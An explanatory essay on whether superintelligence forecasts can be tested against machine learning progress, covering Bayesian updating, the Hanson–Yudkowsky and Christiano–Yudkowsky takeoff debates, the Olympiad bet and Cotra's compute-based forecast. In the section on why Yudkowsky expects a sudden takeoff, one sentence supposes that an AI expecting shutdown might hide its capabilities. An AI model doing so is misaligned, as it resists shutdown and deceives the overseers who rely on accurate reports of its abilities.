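# Whether long-range forecasts about superintelligence can be tested against machine learning progress

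## What it means to test a forecast whose endpoint has not arrived

Forecasts about superintelligence are claims about whether, when and how artificial intelligence will exceed human ability. They are about as old as the field. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by the year 2000 machines would pass for human in conversation about 30% of the time. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) draws on a database of 257 AI predictions made from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, for experts and non-experts alike, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open.

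Newer forecasts are more detailed, and more people act on them. As of December 2026, superintelligence has not arrived, so nobody can score the part of the forecast that people care about most. But anyone can look at progress in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. How much we can learn about the endpoint from that progress depends on exactly what the forecaster claimed and what people with other views expected to see.

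### When, how fast, by what mechanism, with what outcome

Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the 2025 scenario AI 2027, uses nearly this definition in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the term for a system more capable than large organisations of humans. An AI could outperform every individual expert without meeting that second definition.

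Such differences can shift a date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI improving AI, where each gain speeds up the next. Genewein and colleagues distinguish two shapes of growth. In exponential growth, the doubling time stays fixed. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity itself, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes twelve months and every later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings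 fit into twenty-four months. No physical process grows this way for long. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to bend such a curve into an S well before the singularity, but nobody knows where the bend would come.

A forecast of superintelligence usually combines claims about when it will arrive, how fast the takeoff will be, what mechanism will drive it, and how it will turn out for people. AI 2027 predicts superintelligence around 2027, with a takeoff of about a year driven by automated AI research, ending in either catastrophe or a narrow escape. Such a forecast could be partly right, since superintelligence might arrive in the predicted year through a different mechanism, or AI research might automate itself without the result being dangerous. A year of rapid progress in AI coding tools is evidence about timing and perhaps mechanism, but it is hardly any evidence about whether the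 eventual system will share human aims.

Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions differently, by their form. Timelines and outcome predictions give dates for milestones. Scenarios, in their sense, are conditional claims, such as that mass unemployment will follow if someone builds cheap human-level AI. Plans are claims that a given method will reach a given goal, such as building AI by scanning a brain. Their last category, "issues and metastatements", covers claims about obstacles or the whole field, including claims that AI is impossible. A "scenario forecast" now usually means something else, however, a dated, step-by-step story that its writers offer as one of several plausible paths.

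### A story and a probability distribution

A scenario forecast describes one path in detail, whereas a probability distribution spreads belief over all the possible outcomes. Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole less likely. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the complete story is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If each step has an 80% chance, it is about 11%. So a reader can find every step convincing and still be right to think that the complete story won't happen.

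Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to come true, but he accepts the greater risk of error because a specific story gives other people something to disagree with. For example, the AI 2027 team had to pick a particular set of goals for its fictional AIs, and he recalls giving the set they picked perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. If a critic finds in 2030 that this detail was wrong, that will match what the writers already expected.

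Always writing down the likeliest next step also distorts a forecast, because it leaves out events that are unlikely in any one month but likely over several years. In Lifland's example, something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. The best guess for any single month is that nothing strange happens, so a writer who follows the best guess produces a story with no strange events, even though the chance of at least one over three years is about 67%. Timelines that add up the most likely length of every step similarly tend to come out too short, because a step that should take six months can finish at most six months early but can run years late.

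The same lopsidedness separates the mode, the single most likely year, from the median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. For example, a forecaster might give superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the other 47% spread thinly over later decades and the possibility that it never arrives. Her mode is 2027, even though she thinks there is an 80% chance that it won't arrive that year, and her median is in 2030.

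Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, moved his median for human-level AI from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario was published. The team kept the story set in 2027 because that was still his most likely year and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, because changing it would have been annoying. When the team released a new model some months later, The Guardian and other papers compared the old most likely year with the new model's output at median settings. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, so measuring the change from 2027 overstates it by a year.

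### Falsifiability, and who takes the blame for a miss

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Armstrong and colleagues use this idea to define a prediction as any falsifiable statement about future AI, and say that someone who believes a prediction should expect to see different things from someone who doesn't.

Much writing about AI isn't in testable form, so Armstrong and colleagues try to extract the part that can be tested. For example, the philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can match a mind, because a formal system cannot recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence (which in effect means "this sentence cannot be proved in this system"). The argument puts no limit on what a machine might do, so no machine could refute it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that behind it is a testable hunch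 that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. This claim is far weaker than Lucas's, and he might well disown it. Extraction usually weakens a view in this way, and a critic can misuse it by extracting a silly version of a view he dislikes.

A deeper difficulty with Popper's test is that a claim about superintelligence in the 2030s implies nothing about next year without auxiliary assumptions, such as that spending on chips keeps growing, no government intervenes, the benchmark measures the skill in question, and companies release their best systems. If the forecast and these assumptions together imply an observation that does not occur, it follows only that they are not all true. The forecaster can keep the forecast and reject an assumption.

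The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906. Physics also shows that keeping a theory and blaming another assumption can be sound. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, blamed an unseen planet, and found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, but there was no unseen planet, and the error was in Newton's theory.

Some forecasters put an assumption in writing beforehand. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, probably in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That is better than inventing the condition afterwards. It still leaves room for an argument in 2028 about whether some company's delay was substantial. (Critics make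 a harsher complaint about forecasts of AI catastrophe, that no observation short of the catastrophe could count against them.)

To find the unstated assumptions in a forecast that merely extends a trend, Armstrong and colleagues propose imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, holds up fairly well, though it may depend on a market economy. The economist Robin Hanson's model holds up less well, because it projects the next technological revolution from the dates of earlier ones, such as farming and industry, and a different climate or less European coal could have shifted those dates considerably.

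### Odds instead of verdicts

Bayesian reasoning gives up on the verdict and asks how far a result should shift belief between rival hypotheses:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds of one hypothesis against another before the result, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

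Suppose there is a 25% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years ("Fast") and a 75% chance that it doesn't ("Slow"), which gives odds of 1 to 3. An AI then passes the licensing exams of every medical specialty in one afternoon, and the result makes headlines. But models had been improving towards this for years, so it had a 95% chance of happening under Fast and a 90% chance under Slow. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, which raises the chance of Fast from 25% to 26%.

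A month later, an AI company's accounts show a less striking result: its research output has tripled in a year with the same staff and computers. If this had a 40% chance under Fast and a 4% chance under Slow, the ratio is 10. Starting again from a 25% chance of Fast, or odds of 1 to 3, the odds become 10 to 3 and the chance of Fast rises to 77%. The size of the update depends on how much more likely the result was under Fast than under Slow. It doesn't depend on how impressive the result looks or whether it was likely under Fast, which at 40% it wasn't.

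The formula also shows how much a forecaster can defend her theory by blaming a failed prediction on an assumption. Suppose she gives her theory H a 50% chance, and H together with assumption A guarantees some milestone by next year. In every other case, the milestone has a 30% chance. The year passes without it. If she had been 90% sure of A beforehand, the probability of H falls to 9%. If she had been only 50% sure, it falls to 33%. She can blame A in both cases, but this protects H only to the extent that she doubted A in advance.

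None of this determines what probability a person should start with. Someone who began at 1% on Fast and read the same accounts would end at 9%, and would still disagree with the person at 77%. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that most disputes over AI's future are like this, because people bring different views of how technology develops over long periods, and technical facts don't settle them. Sarma and colleagues find something similar within single organisations, where people with similar training look at the same data and reach very different conclusions. Enough strong evidence would overcome different starting points, but disagreement about the likelihood ratio itself is a worse problem. People often disagree about it here because "Slow" covers several hypotheses. It includes both someone who expects progress to stall next year and someone who expects forty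 years of steady improvement, and they would assign very different probabilities to the company's accounts. The forecasters' past scores can't settle whose likelihoods to trust either, because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the field has no resolved forecasts on which to calibrate.

### What today's belief implies about tomorrow's

Before the accounts came out, the chance of seeing that threefold jump was 13% (a quarter of 40% plus three quarters of 4%). Seeing it would raise the chance of Fast to 77%, and not seeing it would lower the chance to about 17%. The average of those two results, weighted by their probabilities of 13% and 87%, is 25%, exactly the starting belief.

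In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, set out the rule that today's belief must equal the average of the beliefs one expects to hold after seeing the evidence. He illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a virtuous one, since they believed witches pretend to be good, and they treated fear and calm in prison the same way. Anyone who followed a single trial would have heard only the argument that fit that defendant, and might have found it reasonable. Yudkowsky gives this as the reason scientists write down their predictions before an experiment.

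In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) applies the rule to AI forecasters, including himself. He first explains that the rule allows people to predict the direction in which they will change their minds. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect the morning paper to make her surer. This is consistent with the rule because the large chance of a small rise in her confidence is balanced by the small chance of a large fall, so the average of her possible future confidence levels is still 99%.

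He then uses the example of GPT-6, which was a hypothetical successor to GPT-4 at the time. Suppose a person thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% plus 0.2 × 10%, which is 42%. Carlsmith suspects that many such people say 10% because the danger feels abstract, and that they will sharply raise their estimate when they encounter the real system. They would call the increase a response to evidence, although they had already expected that evidence.

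It follows that the chance of a belief growing x-fold can be at most 1/x. If someone at 1% had more than a one-in-ten chance of later reaching 10%, those cases alone would pull the average of their possible future estimates above 1%. Carlsmith had broken a similar rule. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of the relevant kind of AI existing by then at 65%. Together these numbers implied that if such AI existed, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. He soon realized he would put it much higher, and more than doubled his 5% estimate. New evidence may have justified the change, but he allows that he may simply have been wrong before. He thinks a person in that position should say "oops" rather than cling to the old number for the sake of consistency.

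A forecaster's estimate can also drift for good reasons. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A boat has an 80% chance of meeting a waterfall, and one waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passenger's risk of death is 8%. A mile on, the passenger doesn't see the sign that would have said "no waterfall", so the risk rises to 10%. The passenger could see that rise coming and still expects to live. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely and catastrophe is unlikely should expect to grow somewhat more worried for a while. But the rise in the example is only two percentage points, so it doesn't justify a jump to 50%.

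A forecaster's median arrival date tends to move later as years pass without superintelligence. When 2027 ends without it, the invented forecaster with the 2030 median must remove the 20% she had put on that year, and her median moves past 2030 even though nothing surprising has happened. A median that slips by a year or so is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. It is safer to track the probability of a fixed statement, such as "superintelligence by 2035", because the rule of averages applies to it.

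### Three questions for any result

How well a result tests a long-range forecast depends on whether someone predicted the result in advance, whether a rival view implied a different one, and whether it bears on the endpoint or only on the path towards it. A recent event shows that a result can meet some of these conditions but not others.

In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an achievement whose date nobody could predict, because it needed new insight and not just more work. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how often prime numbers occur. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it together with the company's model Claude, in 17 million lines of machine-checked code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports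 that Yudkowsky called it the one mathematical result "named, in advance" as a warning sign of dangerous AI.

There is less evidence that the prediction was stated in advance than this suggests. Williams points to a passage in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which an AI that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. Bostrom was imagining what a superintelligence might do with such a task, not predicting that only something close to superintelligence could complete it.

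Rival forecasters did predict otherwise, at least about mathematics. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem (a short list of famous open problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis) would be solved by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated about 2050. So the proof counts heavily against slow forecasts for AI in mathematics. It counts less against people who think superintelligence is far off, since many of them had made no prediction about the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo had also been circulating a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, for months, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, an unaided human was able to solve the problem in the same year, and the likelihood ratio shrinks.

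Williams raises the possibility that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that the same systems might struggle to plan a wedding. A proof checker gives an AI immediate feedback on whether a step is valid, and very few other tasks have an equivalent. How much this result should raise someone's estimate of the chance of early superintelligence therefore depends on whether they think skill at proofs goes along with skill at most other things. If they do, it should raise the estimate a lot, and if they think the two are nearly separate, it should hardly change it. The proof doesn't show which view is right.

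## The debate over sudden or gradual takeoff, and the Mathematical Olympiad bet

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that takeoff will be sudden. He debated this first with the economist Robin Hanson and later with Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Both expected a more gradual change. Some results are now available. In 2023 a blogger scored the predictions Hanson and Yudkowsky had made during their debate, and in 2025 a bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano on the International Mathematical Olympiad came due.

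### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 to 2013

Yudkowsky predicted that some AI would become far more capable within weeks or even hours, until it could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He expected this "FOOM", as he called it, to be local, meaning that a single project's AI would improve itself until it could out-think everyone else. He thought that about ten insights, perhaps only one or two of them important, separated the AI of the day from such a system. His organisation, the Singularity Institute, had been seeking money to build one.

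Hanson expected something more like the spread of farming or industry, in which many people invent tools and each tool helps others to invent the next. He thought that big insights are rare, and that most useful technologies also need thousands of small ones, which build up across a large community. He agreed that an economy containing machine minds would grow very fast by today's standards. But he thought the whole economy would speed up together, with AI projects trading improvements, so that no single project could get far ahead of the rest.

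*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) scores the incidental predictions in about 700 pages of blog posts, debate transcripts and papers. The reviewer looked for claims on which strong evidence had since come in, and asked whether that evidence would have surprised someone who believed Hanson more than someone who believed Yudkowsky, or the reverse.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's call |
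|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or a scanned and simulated human brain? | AI | The simulated brain, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one AI project help the others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
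| Does AI need the knowledge that humans have built up? | Not much, given the right design | Very much | Unclear |
| Will progress come from a few big insights or many small ones? | A few | Many | Hanson, on one reading |

Yudkowsky's most striking miss was on computing power. He estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. But the deep learning boom began in 2012, when AlexNet's developers used graphics chips to train a far larger image-recognition network than they otherwise could have. For most of the next decade, the computing power used for training doubled about every six months. The field also developed as Hanson expected on sharing. Most developers settled on one design, the transformer, so an improvement to it helps with speech, images and text.

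The question about human knowledge shows how much the scorer's choices matter. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without studying human games, and Yudkowsky counted this as a win. Hanson replied that it was weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without human knowledge. Language models support Hanson's view, since developers train them on a large part of everything people have written. In 2023 the reviewer was unsure which kind of system would matter more for general intelligence. Hanson's case has become stronger since then, because the systems that later won Olympiad gold were language models.

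The answer to the last question depends on what the debaters meant. The many small refinements behind GPT-4 fit Hanson's view if the question is about the kind of work that improves AI, but the evidence favours Yudkowsky if it is about whether one simple design can learn many different skills. Yudkowsky later recalled making this second point to Hanson, using the example that humans design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", but the reviewer searched the text and couldn't find the argument. Overall, the reviewer put Hanson a little ahead and thought that reasonable weightings could give anything from a tie to a clear Hanson win. Yudkowsky has instead concluded that events went even further in his direction than he had predicted.

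Hanson's three clearest wins overlap as evidence, because shared designs, shared improvements and the need for enormous computers all make it harder for a lone project to get far ahead of everyone else. They are strong evidence against a takeoff in a basement, but much weaker evidence against any sudden takeoff, since one could still happen inside a company that owns one of the world's largest data centres. A reader of the review criticised both men more harshly, arguing that a prediction may have been astrology all along if people still dispute how it turned out after its time has passed.

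### Christiano's criterion

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano made the gradual view testable by defining it as the claim that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, notes that output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

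Suppose world output starts at 100. In one future it grows by 19% a year, reaches 200 after four years, and doubles again to 400 in the fifth. In another it grows by 3% a year, reaches 113 after four years, and then doubles to 225 in the fifth. Christiano is right in the first future and wrong in the second. The word "complete" rules out the last four years of the second future, when output also doubles, but only because they include the fifth year.

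People call Christiano's view "slow takeoff", which is a little misleading because he expects AI to change the world a great deal before superintelligence arrives. He therefore expects the years just before it to be stranger than Yudkowsky does. According to Alexander, Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one third.

Paul Christiano's main argument for a gradual takeoff is that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. If a small change could make an AI ten times as useful, companies competing for profit would probably have made it already. Likewise, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it, and people will use the mediocre one.

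### Why Yudkowsky expects a break

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, but he doubts that its effect will be only slightly smaller. He thinks self-improving AI has a threshold like that of a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces on average 0.999 new ones, then after 10,000 generations the reaction has shrunk to about one 22,000th of its starting size. If each produces 1.001, it has grown about 22,000-fold. An engineer comparing the two almost identical reactor designs would see steady progress.

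Alexander had trouble with the comparison to a nuclear chain reaction. Neutrons that don't cause further reactions are lost, but an AI keeps its past improvements, so any AI that can reliably improve itself is over the threshold in some sense, even if each step takes years. He also couldn't see why an AI shouldn't be able to do two thirds of the work in AI research, since interns presumably do about that much in some laboratories, while the professor solves the problems they can't.

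Yudkowsky's other favourite example is human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, yet only humans build spaceships, so a modest change in design can apparently produce a huge range of new abilities. Christiano answers that the jump was possible because evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology and so had missed easy gains, whereas AI companies look for such gains all the time. Yudkowsky replies that humans weren't selected for building reactors either, but gained the ability as a by-product of something more general.

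Even if AI improves smoothly, Yudkowsky doesn't expect world output to reflect it. In 2021 he said he expected growth of about 5% a year to continue until everyone suddenly died. Regulators can take years to approve a self-driving car, but a dangerous AI doesn't have to wait for approval. An AI that expects people to shut it down might also hide how capable it is.

Forecasters also have to choose which measure of progress to predict. In a comment on the published debate that Alexander discusses, the forecaster Matthew Barnett pointed out that language models up to GPT-3 had improved quite steadily on a standard test of how well they predict text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have used that trend to predict at what point the models would become useful. Christiano answered that he would happily predict money earned, jobs done or any other measure Yudkowsky proposed.

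### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in online chats in September 2021, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra joined for part of the discussion. Christiano kept offering to bet. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky said AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, had surprised gradualists, without saying what would surprise them next.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how surprising AlphaGo had been. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's Go programs were about five years ahead of the earlier trend, then recalculated and got about ten. He attributed the jump to how little money had previously been invested in Go, and expected fewer such jumps as AI became a huge industry. Yudkowsky worried that anyone who can choose the measure and the explanation afterwards can make almost any history look smooth.

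The deeper problem was that Yudkowsky and Christiano expected similar things in the near term. Both extrapolated existing trends for the next few years, though Yudkowsky expected those trends to end in disaster at some unknown point. For example, Christiano guessed that revenue from Codex, an early AI coding assistant, would start small and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or made a massive leap within two. At one point he offered to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's specific story.

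A vague forecast like this can still score worse than a precise one. Suppose Christiano had given steady doubling a 60% chance and Yudkowsky 30%. If it then happened, the likelihood ratio would be 2 in Christiano's favour, even though Yudkowsky had never ruled it out. But they never agreed on numbers for Codex. Bets on the takeoff itself were also flawed, because Yudkowsky could win them only when the world was about to end.

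Yudkowsky named three things that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was: the world economy doubling within four years, ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, and a $10 trillion training run. Christiano didn't really expect the second, and expected the third only after people had faced the dangers of advanced AI. He suggested milder versions, such as a $1 billion training run. Such a result wouldn't refute anybody, but he thought worldviews are more often "modestly undermined" than falsified.

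### The Olympiad bet

They finally found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. Gold medals go to about the top 8% of contestants and usually require five complete solutions, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*.

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under the contest's time limits in one of the years 2022 to 2025. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold, and when he didn't revise this, Christiano treated it as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky made no forecast for the hardest problem.

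Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, which might have allowed a system built after that summer's contest. Christiano said on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would judge by the 2025 contest and an AI built before it. He had already written a rule for choosing the hardest problem: it was problem 6, unless that was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case problem 3 counted.

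In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve to yes. Neither model solved problem 6, so the event he had given a 4% chance didn't happen that year. It nearly happened in 2024, when Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6. But that year problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under his rule, problem 3 counted instead, and AlphaProof hadn't solved it.

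The likelihood ratio is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, or one bit (one doubling of the odds). Someone who had trusted both forecasts equally should now give Yudkowsky's a weight of 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. That is about an eighth of a bit, and would have raised the same person's weight on Christiano's forecast from 50% to 52%.

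One bit of evidence, a likelihood ratio of 2, is weak. Moving from 10% to 90% confidence in a view takes a likelihood ratio of 81, which is more than six independent wins of this size. It also comes from comparing two quick guesses, while the interesting question is how the two theories of takeoff compare. Christiano first wrote that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight as an expert, but he softened this and moved it to a footnote after a reader objected that neither man had put much effort into the question. The reader would have raised that weight by a factor of about 1.05.

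Yudkowsky also thought that gold was unlikely, though less unlikely than Christiano did. Shortly after the post appeared, a trader bet the market's price down from 58% to 40%. Even 40% is 2.5 times Yudkowsky's 16%, a larger ratio than the one between his forecast and Christiano's. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would also have given a probability above 16%, and Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy about the bet. If the commenter was right, the result mainly favors people who expected AI to improve quickly, many of whom expect a gradual takeoff.

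### What Christiano said he would learn

Christiano wrote down how he would change his mind before he knew the result, which few forecasters do. He said that if an AI won gold, he might raise his chance of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. These updates imply likelihood ratios of 2.3 and 2. So he thought the result would be evidence about takeoff, and about as strong as the evidence it would give about the forecasters.

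His reason was that a win would suggest that progress is limited by how much effort people make, rather than by slow, smooth growth in the size of models. If effort is the limit, ability can jump when somebody tries. But in the same post he called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend in Olympiad results to extrapolate, and little money had gone into theorem proving, so a jump there wouldn't refute his claim that progress is smooth where many companies compete.

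How the medal was won complicates his planned update. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) finds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Google had announced in May that one of its models had solved a harder problem from the American olympiad. The main advance was in reliability, as the new models produced five proofs without gaps, with a single attempt at each problem. They were also lucky, because an Olympiad usually has two hard problems and the 2025 one had only one. With the usual two, the same models might have missed gold, and Yudkowsky would then have lost the bet.

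Yudkowsky won on the date, but progress toward the medal looked more like what Christiano describes. AlphaProof had solved four problems in 2024, and general-purpose models solved five in 2025. It seems reasonable for Christiano to raise his estimate of the speed of progress as planned, but to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff by less than planned, because his reason for the second update only partly applies. A critic could fairly object that this changes the terms after the result is known. After the market resolved, one reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* remarked that he had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

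### Which view fits 2025 and 2026 better

Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the Chinese company RedNote announced the first perfect AI score at the Olympiad in July 2026. Huawei announced full marks the same week. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The event that Christiano had given a 4% chance therefore happened about a year after his deadline.

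Six systems from six companies reached the top mark within about a week of each other. Hanson and Christiano would expect this, since they think improvements spread and competitors stay close together. So far, it fits poorly with the idea of one project pulling far ahead. The yearly increase from four problems solved to five to six also looks gradual.

But progress in mathematics continued beyond what Olympiad scores, which have a maximum of 42, can measure. In November 2026, sixteen months after AI systems failed on problem 6, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported. Someone on Yudkowsky's side can say that a jump looks like this to people living through it, and that nobody could have predicted its timing from the smooth trend in Olympiad scores. A gradualist can answer that there were many intermediate results, and that AI got so much better at mathematics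 so quickly because companies were competing hard to improve it.

On balance, the record since 2021 fits Christiano's view better on the shape of progress and Yudkowsky's better on its speed, at least in mathematics. The evidence on shape is weak because Yudkowsky never ruled out several years of steady improvement before a sudden jump. If a gradualist gave such years an 80% chance and Yudkowsky gave them 50%, seeing them would produce a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 favoring the gradualist. Christiano's own criterion has hardly begun to apply, since world output is nowhere near doubling in four years, and Yudkowsky would also expect no such doubling before the jump.

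Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about how AI would take over AI research, which should become visible earlier. Christiano expected it to happen gradually, with AI first doubling the pace of the whole field and then doubling it again in less time. When he asked about AI doing all of the research, Yudkowsky said that sounded like something that happens after the end of the world. A long period in which AI does most of the work of improving AI, with its makers still in control and the pace rising steadily, would therefore be much stronger evidence for Christiano's view than any medal. Researchers have started to measure that pace, but a modest speed-up so far is compatible with both views, because Yudkowsky's threshold could still lie ahead.

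## Forecasts built on computing power: biological anchors and Situational Awareness

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet partly because neither had written down the quantities his view depended on. Ajeya Cotra, who joined part of their debate, had written hers down a year earlier in a report on "biological anchors". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did the same more briefly in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Both use effective compute to predict what AI will be able to do. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the computation, effective compute triples on the same chips. Researchers can measure this growth every year, long before anyone can check the predicted date.

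### Cotra's calculation

Cotra wrote her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. She asked when a project could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, explained her method in a 2022 guide.

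She first asked how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation had gone into producing a brain. Her highest estimate, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), is ten trillion times her lowest.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
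|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
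| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better. This can be measured at once if the network predicts the next word, but might take months if it runs a business. Cotra thought the horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. The evolution anchor assumes about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six figures were far too low.

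She then projected when someone could pay for it. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would rise sharply until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit. She estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

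In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and her probability for 2030 to 15%. She now thought that an AI able to do most AI research would be enough, because it could help build the rest, and that it might learn to do this research mainly from short tasks. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

### Which inputs were wrong

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, and its *Trends in AI* still gave 5x in November 2026. Cotra expected a surge up to 2025, but her rates for prices and spending after that imply growth of only 1.9x a year. There is little sign of such a slowdown yet. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to the November 2026 entries in Epoch AI's *Publications*. Growth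 of 5x a year can't last forever, though, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5x a year, so a training run growing at that rate needs a share of the new chips that doubles every year.

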